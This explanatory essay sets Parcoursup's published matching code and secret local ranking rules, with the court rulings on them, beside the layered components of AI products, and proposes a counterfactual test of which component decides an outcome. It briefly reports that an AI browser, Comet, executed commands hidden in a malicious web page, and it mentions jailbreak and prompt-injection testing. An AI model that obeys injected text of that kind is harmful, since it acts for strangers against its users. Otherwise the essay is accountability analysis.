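# Accountability when the published part of a decision system is not the part that decides

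## How Parcoursup publishes one algorithm and leaves the ranking rules to universities

Algorithmic accountability is the effort to make organisations answer for decisions that software helps them take. Its most familiar tool is disclosure, in which a public authority publishes source code or a company publishes its product's test results so that outsiders can check the work. Disclosure works less well when a decision passes through several programs and groups of people, because an organisation can publish one stage in full while a different stage settles the outcome. AI products have this structure, with instructions, software and filters around a trained model. So does university admission in France, where Parliament, the administrative courts, the Constitutional Council and the national auditors have all dealt with a dispute over which stage to publish.

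Parcoursup is the website through which people apply for the first year of higher education in France. The ministry of higher education opened it in 2018 and is due to replace it in 2028. About 1.05 million people used it to apply in 2026. In *8e rapport annuel au Parlement*, the yearly report of the platform's ethics committee, Roussel, Blaise and colleagues (2026) counted 25,827 programmes at 6,415 institutions for 2025. Some programmes have room for everyone who applies, but in 2025 more than 19,000 people applied for 972 places in law at Paris Panthéon-Assas University.

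Parcoursup replaced an earlier platform, Admission post-bac (APB). French law opens ordinary university degrees to anyone who has passed the baccalauréat, the school-leaving examination, and allows a university to sort applicants only when they outnumber the places. Under APB, a national algorithm sorted them by home district, then by the order in which they had listed their choices, then by family situation, and drew lots to break any remaining ties. According to the *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), a note by the Conseil constitutionnel (Constitutional Council) on its ruling, the data protection authority gave the ministry formal notice in August 2017 that the fully automated procedure broke the law, as did the stock replies the ministry sent to applicants who asked how the algorithm had treated them. A law promulgated on 8 March 2018 replaced that procedure.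 Since then, each institution has ranked its own applicants, and the national software has worked from the resulting lists.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a pupil in her last year at a lycée in Lyon wants to study law at Panthéon-Assas. Between mid-January and mid-March she enters up to ten choices on Parcoursup, without ranking them. (Some choices cover several institutions, each counted as a sub-choice, and she may pick up to twenty of these.) For a law degree she also answers a 25-question self-assessment, but the university's selectors never see the result. By the end of March she completes her file and confirms her choices. Courbon and Gumbs (2026), in *Mission flash sur Parcoursup*, a report to the National Assembly, explain that the choices are unranked so that applicants lose nothing by aiming high. A programme's selectors know only that she has applied to it, not how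 many other choices she has made or which she prefers.

The platform then sends the applicant's file to each programme. The file holds her marks and her teachers' comments from the last two years of school, her result in the French examination that pupils take a year early, a form on which her lycée assesses her prospects, and a letter of motivation if the programme requires one. In most cases the software removes her name, address and age. It leaves the name of her lycée, which matters because some lycées mark much more harshly than others and some programmes have corrected for that.

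At the university, a review committee (*commission d'examen des vœux*) of teaching staff ranks the applicants. The institution sets general criteria, and within them the committee chooses its own detailed criteria, weights and tools. In 2025 it had from 1 April to 31 May to do this work. A programme's local ranking rules, which the French usually call *algorithmes locaux*, are the criteria, weights and spreadsheets it uses to rank its applicants.

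Most committees could hardly process their applications without some calculation. Courbon and Gumbs cite a lycée in Bordeaux that received 2,935 files in 2018 for 96 places in its scientific preparatory classes. Spending ten minutes on each file would have taken one person 489 hours. At the same pace, Panthéon-Assas would need more than 3,100 hours for its law applicants.

The ministry offers committees a ready-made spreadsheet, which half of all programmes used in 2019. The Conseil constitutionnel reproduces a description of it by the ethics committee of the time. One group of columns holds marks, to which the programme assigns coefficients, and another draws on the lycée's assessment form. There is also a compulsory qualitative column, for which the committee has to read the file and give it a mark. Members can also raise a mark by hand, and the spreadsheet keeps a short comment recording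 this. A programme is free to use this tool, another one, or none. For an ordinary university degree, the committee's list is formally a proposal, and the head of the institution takes the decision.

After the committee ranks applicants, national software reorders its list to meet quotas. Rectors, the officials in charge of France's regional education districts, set a minimum share of scholarship holders for most programmes and, for degrees that are not selective by law, a maximum share of applicants from outside the district. Before each round of offers, the software checks whether scholarship holders make up the required share of those already admitted or called. If they do not, it moves waiting scholarship holders up. The Lyon pupil might benefit if she holds a scholarship, but she might also lose out under the residence quota, because the software can first call a Paris applicant whom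 the committee ranked below her. Roussel and colleagues estimate that 17,000 scholarship holders leaving school in 2025 entered programmes that would probably have made them no offer in the main round without the quotas.

The matching algorithm, a national procedure, then turns applicants' choices and programmes' ranked lists into offers. On the opening day it sends offers down the adjusted list. A programme with 100 places may make, say, 120 offers at once to allow for refusals. Selective programmes can refuse applicants outright, but ordinary degrees can only make them an offer or put them on the waiting list. Each time someone declines, the next person moves up. In early June applicants rank the choices for which they are still waiting, so that an offer from one removes the choices ranked below it. Programmes do not see this ranking, and it does not alter anyone's place on the waiting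 list. Three quarters of the people admitted in 2025 waited less than 14 days for the offer they eventually accepted.

Apart from adjusting for the quotas, the national software uses the committee's ranking unchanged. The local ranking rules therefore mostly explain why so many people are ahead of the Lyon pupil.

### What is public

The ministry published the national matching code and its documentation on 21 May 2018. The new law required this. Anyone who receives the platform's source code must also receive a summary of its specification and the algorithm itself. In the ethics committee's first report, *Rapport au parlement du Comité Ethique et Scientifique de Parcoursup*, Lenoir, Berry and colleagues welcomed the publication as unprecedented. Eight years later, Roussel and colleagues call the algorithm fully transparent.

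In January 2018, before the law passed, Jacques Grosperrin, the senator who reported on the bill, wrote that the national code would be of quite limited interest because it no longer ranked anyone. He thought the real question was whether to publish the local algorithms. The Constitutional Council's own commentary acknowledges that a person who knows the national algorithm still cannot tell how a programme ranked its applicants. Publishing the national code in a sense answered the earlier controversy over APB, whose secret national algorithm ranked applicants for oversubscribed degrees. But by the time the ministry published the code, individual programmes were doing the ranking.

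*Un premier bilan de l'accès à l'enseignement supérieur* (2020), a report by France's Cour des comptes (Court of Auditors), found that even at the national level, 99% of Parcoursup's source code remained closed, and that the published remainder was of limited use for understanding or evaluating admissions. This probably does not contradict the ethics committee, because the matching procedure is a small part of a large application and could be published in full while almost all the other code stayed closed.

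The unpublished parts include the search engine's ordering rules, which affect applicants before they have made any choice. Most people find programmes by typing words into the platform's search engine. It orders the results mainly by how closely a programme's title matches the query. Many titles match equally well, and the software breaks these ties with a complicated method that includes an element of chance. The ethics committee described the method in its 2023 report and asked the ministry to publish it, but the ministry did not. In April 2026 Roussel and colleagues asked again, for the code or at least a specification, along with the ranking factors, the tie-breaking rules and the settings that influence the order of display.

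Nobody yet knows how much the search order matters, because the ministry does not record how applicants move through the site. Researchers therefore cannot compare what applicants saw with what they chose. Still, with almost 26,000 programmes in the catalogue, few people will read to the end of a long list, and a programme cannot rank applicants who never came across it. The ministry's sister platform for master's degrees has a simpler search engine, which uses standard technology and breaks ties alphabetically by institution name.

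Applicants now see each programme's broad criteria, but not its local ranking rules. The programme's page gives each criterion a percentage. Academic results might count for 60%, personal qualities for 4%, and activities outside school for 2%. The page also names the subjects and documents that the committee considers, and labels each from "complementary" to "essential". It does not include the spreadsheet, with its coefficient for each subject, its treatment of missing marks, any correction for the applicant's lycée, and the cutoff below which nobody reads further. The committees themselves are responsible for making the displayed criteria match the real ones.

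### The exception in the 2018 law

French public bodies normally cannot keep such rules secret. Source code counts as an administrative document, and anyone may ask for it. An authority that uses an algorithm to make a decision about an individual must tell that person and, on request, explain in intelligible form how far the algorithm contributed, which data it processed and where they came from, which parameters and weights it applied to the person's case, and what operations it performed. Such an authority must also publish online the rules that define its main algorithms. There are exceptions for legally protected secrets, such as those concerning defence.

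Parliament set both duties aside for the review committees, through a paragraph that the government added to the bill by amendment. The paragraph deems the duties satisfied once applicants know that they can ask for the criteria and methods used to examine their own application, and for the educational reasons behind the decision. Its declared purpose is to protect the secrecy of the teaching teams' deliberations. The government took the idea from a 2016 judgment on competitive examinations, in which the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, had protected both the record of a jury's deliberations and the documents the jury prepares for them beforehand.

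Senator Stéphane Piednoir complained that the reform would replace an algorithm that had been criticised but was at least national with somewhat opaque local ones. In reply to such concerns, the minister, Frédérique Vidal, told the Senate that the law already provided for the publication of algorithms, without making clear which ones she meant, and that the amendment only concerned an individual's right to an explanation. Grosperrin had tabled an amendment that would have forced institutions to disclose the features of their local algorithms, but he withdrew it after Vidal assured him that the government's text already met his request. The courts later confirmed that it did not. A few weeks after the withdrawal, the Senate used a separate data protection bill to delete the paragraph. The National Assembly restored it on 12 April 2018 at the government's request.

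### The student union's lawsuits

The Union nationale des étudiants de France (UNEF), a national students' union, opposed the reform. According to its *Bataille contre la sélection* (2019), it began asking universities for their local algorithms in July 2018, and when they did not agree, it turned to the commission on access to administrative documents and then to the courts. In the same text, UNEF complained that applicants did not really know the criteria universities used to sort them.

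In an opinion of 10 January 2019 on the Université des Antilles, in the French Caribbean, the commission deplored the special regime but read it as denying third parties access to universities' ranking rules. It encouraged universities to publish the rules voluntarily.

UNEF nevertheless won its case against that university on 4 February 2019, in the Tribunal administratif de la Guadeloupe's *N° 1801094* (2019). The university had told the court that its committees used data processing with settings they had defined, and that this processing had not replaced their own judgment. The tribunal first considered the wording of the 2018 exception, which mentions only the duty to explain a decision to the person concerned and the duty to publish online. UNEF was a third party relying on the general right to request documents, and that right still applied because the exception does not mention it.

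The tribunal then found that disclosure would not breach the secrecy of the committee's deliberations, because UNEF would receive the criteria, their weights and their order of importance, but not the committee's opinion of any applicant. It ordered the university to hand over the algorithmic procedures and the source code within one month, with a penalty of 100 euros for each day of delay.

Four months later, on 12 June 2019, the Conseil d'État overturned the judgment. It held that a university may refuse to give a student union its rules for processing applications, as AEF info's *Parcoursup : une université peut ne pas communiquer à un tiers les règles* (2019) reported the next day. The court went beyond the wording of the paragraph and considered the parliamentary debates. It concluded that Parliament had meant to create a complete special regime that displaced the general right of access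 as well as the two duties the text names. Only applicants could obtain information, and only about the criteria and methods applied to their own application. The court added that a university could still choose to publish its algorithms.

That reading left UNEF with the option of challenging the statute itself. In parallel cases against the universities of La Réunion and Corsica, it raised a priority question of constitutionality, which lets a party to a lawsuit ask the Constitutional Council to review a law already in force. On 15 January 2020, the Conseil d’État (2020) found the question serious enough to refer to the Constitutional Council. According to AFP's *Parcoursup : le conseil constitutionnel saisi de la publication des algorithmes locaux* (2020), the union's main argument was that such limited disclosure infringed the right of access to administrative documents. The union also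 argued that rejected applicants could not effectively challenge a decision whose basis they could not see.

### The ruling of 3 April 2020

The Constitutional Council's *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020) began by recognising, for the first time, a constitutional right of access to administrative documents in general, a point in UNEF's favour. In 2017 the Council had recognised such a right for public archives. It derived the general right from Article 15 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which gives society the right to hold every public official to account. Parliament may limit the general right for reasons of general interest, provided that the limits are not disproportionate to the aim.

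The Council accepted Parliament's reason for restricting access. Parliament had considered that when a committee uses an algorithm, its choice of criteria and methods cannot be separated from its assessment of each application, so disclosing the criteria and methods would expose the assessment. Parliament had sought to protect the secrecy of the committees' work, and through it their independence and the authority of their decisions.

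The Council then weighed the harm done by the restriction against what remained available, relying heavily on the role of people in the procedure. Institutions do not have to use algorithms. If they do, they cannot decide on an application solely by algorithm; the review committee and then the head of the institution must assess the applicant's merits.

Human assessment takes up only two or three sentences of the reasoning, but it is a large part of what justifies the secrecy. In June 2018, in a data protection case, the Council had held that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm if certain legal secrets prevent it from explaining how the algorithm works. European data protection law also treats fully automated decisions as a special case. The justification for secrecy would therefore be weaker if the human assessment were a formality.

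The Council also listed what applicants can find out. Before applying, they can read what knowledge and skills a programme expects and the general criteria that guide the committee's work. Institutions have had to state these criteria since a decree of March 2019, and third parties can request them too. After a refusal, an applicant can ask how the institution ordered and weighted its criteria, and the reply may include the criteria that an algorithm used.

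People other than applicants, such as unions, researchers, teachers and journalists, could obtain nothing about the criteria that committees had applied, even after the admissions round was over. The Council found this restriction disproportionate and upheld the paragraph subject to a binding condition on how to read it. Once the national procedure has ended, each institution must publish the criteria by which it examined applications, if necessary in a report that respects applicants' privacy, and must say to what extent it used algorithms to do so. Programmes have complied unevenly since. The Council rejected the argument about effective legal challenge because applicants can contest both a refusal of documents and a refusal of admission before the administrative courts.

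UNEF lost the case, but the decision gave universities a duty that the 2018 law did not contain. The duty is modest compared with the Guadeloupe order, in which the tribunal told the university to hand over its procedures and source code. The Council required only the criteria and an account of "to what extent" algorithms played a part, which a programme might satisfy with a paragraph of prose. The information is also released only after each admissions round, so an applicant in March can read last year's criteria, but the committee may change them in April.

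### Setting a formula and judging an applicant

The ruling depends on Parliament's premise that choosing criteria and assessing people are inseparable, which UNEF and its allies disputed most sharply. In their view, setting a formula is not deliberating, because a committee that decides to count mathematics three times and history once has made a rule for all applicants without yet assessing any of them. The Guadeloupe tribunal had made the same distinction, and so had the Défenseur des droits, the national ombudsman, in January 2019. The ombudsman wanted the weights made public before applicants made their choices, and argued that this would reveal the method of assessment while keeping the content of each assessment secret.

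Secrecy is much easier to justify for an admissions committee's drafts and discussions than for its final coefficients. Parcoursup's ethics committee at the time objected to the term "local algorithms" in its January 2020 report. It wrote that admissions committees use spreadsheets, as juries long have, to produce a provisional order for discussing the files, and that the law requires them to examine each one. A committee might well look at the first result, decide that it undervalues a certain kind of applicant, and change the coefficients. The coefficients would then be a product of its deliberation, which is a reason to keep the drafts and discussion secret. But the final coefficients apply to every applicant alike, and the spreadsheet stores them separately from the marks given on reading each file.

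The Court of Auditors (Cour des comptes) published a report on the committees' work on 27 February 2020, five weeks before the ruling. It found that their work was increasingly automated and that they made growing use of the spreadsheet tool to produce a first ranking. It also found that the expectations programmes published did not always match the settings they used. It rejected the comparison with examination juries on which the exception rested, because a jury is sovereign, whereas a review committee only makes proposals to the head of the institution. The auditors recommended publishing every programme's local algorithms and, as AEF info's *Parcoursup : la Cour des comptes recommande de rendre publics les critères* (2020) noted, repealing the secrecy provision.

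The auditors did not have the spreadsheets either, but they were the only outside body with the platform's complete data for the 2019 session. They used these and the 2018 data to train machine-learning algorithms to work out, from applicants' characteristics and the resulting rankings, how some 15,000 local algorithms had operated. The rankings appeared to follow marks, type of baccalauréat, geographical location and, in some programmes, the applicant's lycée. This kind of reconstruction shows which characteristics a ranking follows, but it cannot always show why. A ranking may follow geography because a committee entered a coefficient for it or because geography correlates with something else in the file. The auditors were more definite about the lycée. They found that some programmes had taken it into account to correct for uneven marking, with no guarantee that the correction was objective.

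The conference of university presidents (CPU) was not persuaded by the auditors' report. In a statement issued the same day, *Rapport de la Cour des comptes sur la loi ORE* (2020), it stressed that the auditors had observed only a short period and reaffirmed its confidence in the teaching teams.

The auditors and the Council do not strictly contradict each other, because the auditors described practice and the Council described what the law permits. The Council inferred the guarantee of human assessment from the text of the statute, and its ruling does not refer to the auditors' findings, although its commentary cites them. A committee can satisfy the law by meeting to approve a list that a formula has almost entirely sorted. How often this happens is unknown, and "increasingly automated" is a much weaker description than "automatic". There are signs that it does happen at the lower end of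 the list. Courbon and Gumbs report that some selective programmes eliminate applicants before the final stage on criteria that include their "algorithmic rank", and they fear that the committees with the most files make their first cut on numbers alone. Applicants eliminated in that way are rejected by the formula, even if the committee goes on to discuss the others.

Some decisions are produced in sequence by several separately controlled components, which may be software, written rules or people. An organisation can disclose everything about one of them and still leave outsiders unable to tell why a particular person got a particular result. To hold the organisation to account, outsiders have to find out which component decided the case and get enough information about that component to check it.

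## List the components of an AI product and what is published about each

Most chatbots are chains of programs, only one of which is the model, the trained network that produces text or actions from an input. Suppose a student asks her university's online assistant for an emergency hardship grant of 400 euros. The university set up the assistant on a software company's platform, and the platform calls a model that another company trained. Many business products have these layers.

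### One request, step by step

The student's message first goes through an input filter, a separate check that can block or alter text before the model receives it. If she writes that she has stopped eating properly, a filter for self-harm might send her to a page of helplines, and the model would never receive her request for money. A router then selects a model. Her request is two lines long, so the router may send it to a small, cheap model that is worse at applying rules with exceptions.

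The scaffolding, the software that runs the model in steps, then assembles everything the model will receive. The system prompt goes at the top and contains standing instructions from the platform company or the university, which might include treating any request without a bank statement as incomplete. Documents retrieved by a search program, such as the grant rules, go below it, along with any notes the product has kept from earlier conversations, which developers usually call its memory. If the search returns last year's rules, which had a lower income ceiling, the model will probably apply that ceiling.

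The model's first output may be a tool call, which is a structured request for another program to do something, such as look up the student's enrolment. The scaffolding runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the scaffolding reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. If the enrolment database does not respond, one product will try again later, while another will treat the student as not enrolled.

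An output filter checks the answer and can replace it with a stock refusal. An officer in the student finance office then receives a recommendation and pays or withholds the grant. An officer with 300 recommendations to clear before lunch may approve them all without reading them.

The student can lose her grant at any of these points even if the model performs exactly as it did in its developer's tests. Strangers can also write part of the model's input. In 2025, security researchers found that Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, could execute text on a malicious web page as commands (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*).

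The components also differ in who controls them and how fast they can change. In the table below, "deployer" means the organisation that uses the product under its own authority, which here is the university.

| Component | Who usually controls it | How fast it can change | What the user sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input and output filters | Model developer, platform or deployer, sometimes all three | Minutes for a setting, longer for a retrained filter | Perhaps a refusal, seldom its source |
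| Router | Whoever runs the product | Minutes | Sometimes a model's name |
| System prompt | Platform and deployer | Minutes | Usually nothing |
| Retrieved documents and memory | Deployer, user and authors of outside pages | At any moment | Sometimes links or a list of saved notes |
| Model | Its developer | Weeks or months to train, minutes to swap for another | Sometimes a version name |
| Tools | Deployer and outside services | At any moment | Sometimes a log of actions |
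| Scaffolding | Platform | Minutes to days | Sometimes a log of steps |
| Person who acts on the result | Deployer | As soon as staff get new instructions | The decision, not always the reasons |

The deployed configuration is the exact combination of model, prompt, router, scaffolding, tools, settings and filters that a user gets on a given date. A new model takes far longer to make than a new prompt, so a test report from March may still describe the model accurately in November, even though the configuration may have changed dozens of times. Users can rarely reconstruct an earlier configuration. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 agents, which are AI products that carry out tasks with tools. Ten showed a detailed record of the agent's actions, and six showed a summary of its reasoning without the individual tool steps. Twelve gave users no way to monitor usage, or only notified them when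 they hit a limit.

### What developers publish

Developers describe their products in several kinds of document. A system card covers a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and a model specification sets out how the model should behave. Companies also keep change logs, and some publish system prompts. The system card usually has the most detail on safety, and it is mostly about the model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), issued for GPT-5.2, covers the model's data and training and then its "baseline model safety evaluations". These include tests of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), prompt injection (the kind of attack that worked on Comet), hallucinations and deception.

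Two academic indexes allow a comparison across companies, though both describe 2025. The first, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports for the other six with some help from an AI agent. All 13 could then contest or add to the draft, and their responses raised the average score by almost ten points.

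The scoring standard is fairly strict. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the index from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives OpenAI one point across the first 29 indicators, for naming its web crawler and explaining how sites can opt out. The scorers gave nothing for the phrase "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality" in OpenAI's system card for its o3 model, because it does not identify the methods.

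In the second index, Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 fields of information for each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025. They used public documents and correspondence with the companies, and ran no tests. Each company had four weeks to correct its entry, but companies made substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. An empty field therefore means the researchers found nothing public, though the company may well have done the work privately.

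| Component | Document that would describe it | Wan and colleagues, 13 model developers | Staufer and colleagues, 30 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filters | System card, safety pages | Average of 75% on safeguards in use | 9 document no guardrails |
| Router | Product notes | No indicator | 9 let users choose among several providers' models |
| System prompt | Published prompt | One indicator; the default prompt for one channel is enough | No overall figure |
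| Retrieved documents and memory | Product notes | No indicator | A field for memory, no overall figure |
| Model | System card, specification, change log | 12 publish capability tests, 4 publish risk tests at release, 13 keep a change log | Almost all use GPT, Claude or Gemini models |
| Tools | Developer documentation | 9 name the agent protocols they support | 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools |
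| Scaffolding | Source code, system card for the agent | No indicator | 7 publish their framework's code, 4 have their own system card |
| Person or institution that acts | Usage and impact reports | Average of 25% on usage data, 29% on impact | No overall figure |

All 13 companies keep a change log for the model, the component that takes longest to replace. The first index has no indicator for a log of changes to prompts, routers or filters, so a company could change them every week without affecting its score. Six of the 13 had no published protocol for numbering and retiring versions of the model.

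### Models, deployment and agents

In the first index, companies averaged 27% of the available points for resources, 46% for the model and 49% for use. The points for use come largely from documents that set rules, so the slightly higher score does not necessarily show that companies reveal more about deployment than about their models. Companies averaged 69% on acceptable use policies, which tell customers what they may do, and 67% on policies for the model's behaviour. They averaged 43% on monitoring after release, and less on who uses the models and with what effect. No company gave detailed figures on how much people use its main model.

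The high score for safeguards in use also needs careful interpretation. One indicator covers whether the developer provides built-in or recommended defences against attacks to companies that build on its model. A developer can earn that point by offering a filter that its customers never turn on. Staufer and colleagues found the same arrangement among platforms for building agents, which generally offer optional guardrails and publish little about built-in ones. The two indexes are therefore compatible, because developers score on one for making a safeguard available, while the other measures safeguards around a particular product.

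Disclosure about the model is not especially good either. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on the indicators covering basic facts such as the model's size and architecture. Twelve companies published capability tests, but only two released the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat them. Wan and colleagues report that the average total fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and read this as a decline in transparency. Some of it certainly is, since AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute in 2024 and no longer does. But only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two editions, and the team made several of the others stricter, so it is hard to know how much of the fall is due to the companies' conduct.

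For agents, the missing information is concentrated in safety. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 17% of all the fields they checked, but for 56% of the fields on safety, evaluation and social impact (135 of 240). The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers could document outside testing for only three agents. Nine agents had published capability scores, often without any safety results.

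Only four of the agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper counts two.) The rest relied on documents about the underlying model or had none. Much of an agent's risky behaviour depends on its tools, memory and planning software. For example, a model with access to a payment system can carry out a bad instruction that it could otherwise only write. Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers who rely on documentation of the model alone may get false assurance.

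Information was missing from 66% of the safety fields for business platforms and 44% for chat products. Business customers may receive more under contract than the public can see, which would help the university in the example somewhat, but not the student.

### Why responsibility scatters

If the student loses her grant because the search returned old rules and the prompt discouraged the model from questioning them, fault is hard to assign. One person forgot to update the documents, and someone else wrote the prompt assuming they were current.

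In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. One is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning moral responsibility for an outcome that several people caused. The others are the habits of treating software bugs as nobody's fault and of blaming the computer, and companies' ability to own software without being liable for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum wrote with three colleagues, applies these barriers to machine learning. Blaming the computer is particularly easy with a chatbot, because people may say "the AI refused" when an employee set a filter's threshold too low.

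*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes how the problem of many hands, which can occur inside a single company, becomes harder between companies. In an algorithmic supply chain, several organisations linked by flows of data contribute to one outcome. The university sends text to the platform, the platform sends it on to the model's developer, and the answer comes back the same way. Each organisation can see its immediate suppliers and customers but often not the ones beyond, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. The university may therefore not know which company's filter blocked a message. Chains can also cross borders, so companies can choose where to place an activity partly by how strict the local rules are.

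A review of the paper in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that most regulatory proposals assume some organisation can control the system's inputs, structure or outputs, but in a supply chain there may be no such organisation. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that knowledge of risks may also fail to pass along the chain, because a supplier may keep a known risk confidential for commercial reasons or not realise that it has created one. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls the empirical record of who supplies whom relatively underdeveloped.

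The two accounts support different remedies. If the main problem is many hands within a company, the company can name someone to answer for the whole product, and outsiders don't need to know which team made the mistake. That works less well in a supply chain, where the organisation that answers to the student may have no right to inspect what its suppliers did. That organisation would first need contracts or laws that require suppliers to share that information.

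More information may not be enough. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) question the assumption that a person who can see into a system can understand and govern it. They list ten limits of transparency, including that disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it, and that an organisation can bury the important page among thousands of others. They propose examining how a system's software, people and institutions work together, as well as looking inside its parts.

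Ananny and Crawford's argument applies strongly to AI models. Someone who reads the hardship assistant's prompt learns what the university asked for, but not how reliably the model complies, and published prompts also leave things out. The argument applies much less to a Parcoursup spreadsheet, because a rejected applicant with the coefficients and her own marks could work out her calculated score by hand. Ananny and Crawford accept that seeing a system's inner workings can give insight and prompt further investigation. They object to stopping at disclosure, so their argument gives a university no reason to withhold its formula.

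### How far the Parcoursup comparison holds

Parliament defended the secrecy of Parcoursup's ranking rules on the grounds that the committees that wrote them were independent. The committees were only partly independent, since many used the ministry's spreadsheet, but that independence gave them an interest of their own to protect.

A company that runs the whole chain cannot make that argument. According to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffolding of ChatGPT Agent and can see the setting in which it operates. If such a company documents only its model, it is choosing which of its own information to publish. It may have good reasons, since a detailed account of a filter can help people get round it and competitors would like to read its prompts. Security is not always a convincing reason, though. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google cite security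 when they withhold some information, yet both disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the point for that disclosure.

Apart from the large American AI companies and the Chinese developers, the makers of the 30 agents mainly rely on other companies' models. For example, HubSpot, a business software company, offers Breeze, which lets customers build agents by filling in templates. HubSpot runs the software that coordinates the agent, OpenAI supplies the models, and the customer configures and deploys the agent. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product in which neither the platform nor the business customer fully controls or sees the other's contribution. This arrangement resembles Parcoursup, except that Breeze's customers cannot inspect the model, whereas a French review committee can at least read the national matching algorithm.

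The comparison also overstates how much AI developers disclose. The ministry published the matching procedure itself, as code that a programmer can read and follow. Developers mostly publish reports about their models, such as system cards, which are closer to a test report on the matching algorithm than to the algorithm. Five of the 13 companies in the first index release their main model's weights, the numbers that training produces, but nobody can read a hospital rule or a grant rule from those numbers as they could from code.

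An AI product may also lack the human assessment that Parcoursup's rules require. Breeze needs a person's approval by default, but customers can set up agents that start automatically and act in the background without it.

Finally, Parcoursup's stages are easier to separate than the components of an AI product, because the national software leaves each committee's ranking largely unchanged. An AI product's components change one another's effects. An instruction in the prompt takes effect only through a model, and a different model may apply it more strictly. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that a risk can arise from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and appear only once the product is in use. The student could have complete documents on all eight components and still not know which one caused her to lose the grant. To find out, someone would have to change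 one component, keep the others fixed, and run her request again.

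## Test which component determines the outcome

A component is decisive in a particular case if replacing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the outcome. To test for this, collect a set of cases and record what the system decides in each. Then replace one component, put the same cases through again and count the outcomes that differ:

R = (1/n) × Σ 1[ f(xᵢ; c, r) ≠ f(xᵢ; c′, r) ]

Here n is the number of cases and xᵢ is one of them. The component in use is c, its replacement is c′, and r stands for all the other components. The outcome is f, and the square bracket counts as 1 if the two outcomes differ and 0 if they match. If R is 0.2 for the hardship assistant's system prompt, replacing that prompt with c′ changes the outcome for one student in five.

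Holding the rest constant is harder than it looks in the formula. The tester has to freeze the retrieved documents, the memory and the model version, and replay recorded answers from the enrolment database, because an outage between the two runs would otherwise count towards R. People are even harder to hold constant. A finance officer who has already seen a file cannot look at it afresh, and using a colleague for the second run changes the officer as well as the component being tested.

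### Six applicants for three places

Suppose a programme with three places ranks six applicants on their marks out of 20 in maths and French. Only one applicant, D, holds a scholarship. The committee might weight the two subjects equally, or give maths 80% and French 20%.

| Applicant | Maths | French | Score with equal weights | Score with 80% maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 16 | 11 | 13.5 | 15.0 |
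| B | 14 | 14 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| C | 11 | 18 | 14.5 | 12.4 |
| D (scholarship) | 13 | 12 | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| E | 18 | 8 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| F | 10 | 14 | 12.0 | 10.8 |

C, B and A get the three places when the weights are equal. With 80% of the weight on maths, E comes top and C drops to fifth, so E is admitted instead of C. Two of the six outcomes change, and R is one third. In the next case, the national software reserves one of the three places for a scholarship holder.

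| | Equal weights | 80% maths | Outcomes the weights change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reserve | C, B, A | E, A, B | 2 of 6 |
| One place reserved | C, B, D | E, A, D | 4 of 6 |

The same change of weights now alters the results of A, B, C and E, and R doubles to two thirds, although the committee has done nothing different.

A reader could not learn either set of weights from the published allocation code, because the code works the same way whether the committee's list begins with C or E.

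The decisive component also differs between applicants. No weighting of maths and French would put D in the top three, so D's admission depends only on the reserve. For C and E, only the weights matter. B has the same mark in both subjects, so B scores 14 under any weights, which is always enough when all three places are open. But if the software reserves a place, B's admission depends on the weights. R averages over these differences and holds only for one setting of the other components.

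R also has a ceiling when applicants compete for places. If new weights gave all 972 law places at Panthéon-Assas to different people, 1,944 of the more than 19,000 outcomes would change, but R would be only about 10%. For admissions, it is probably better to report the share of places that go to different people, which is 100% in this example.

### Choosing the replacement

In the example without a reserve, E displaces C when the maths weight is 60%, and every heavier weight up to 100% has the same effect. A tester who tried only 55% would find that nobody's result changed, and might conclude that the weights hardly matter.

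It makes sense to test several realistic replacements, such as last year's version or the coefficients of a similar programme, and to choose them before seeing any results. Otherwise a company that wants its filter to look harmless can compare it with a nearly identical one. Deleting a component is usually a poor test. An assistant with no system prompt, for example, may fail at almost everything, which would show that it needs a prompt but not that the current wording left the student without her grant.

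The choice depends partly on what people regard as normal. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a formal definition of causation that accounts for normality and typicality, because both are known to influence what people call a cause. If the reserve had existed for years and the committee had changed its weights last week, most people would blame the weights for B's rejection, even though the rejection required both.

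R also depends on which cases are sampled. Applicants with top marks in everything get in under almost any rule, so a sample full of them gives a low R. A random sample of real cases shows how often a component matters in ordinary use. A sample of borderline cases shows whom the component affects, but the R it gives is a poor estimate for the system as a whole.

### Repeated runs

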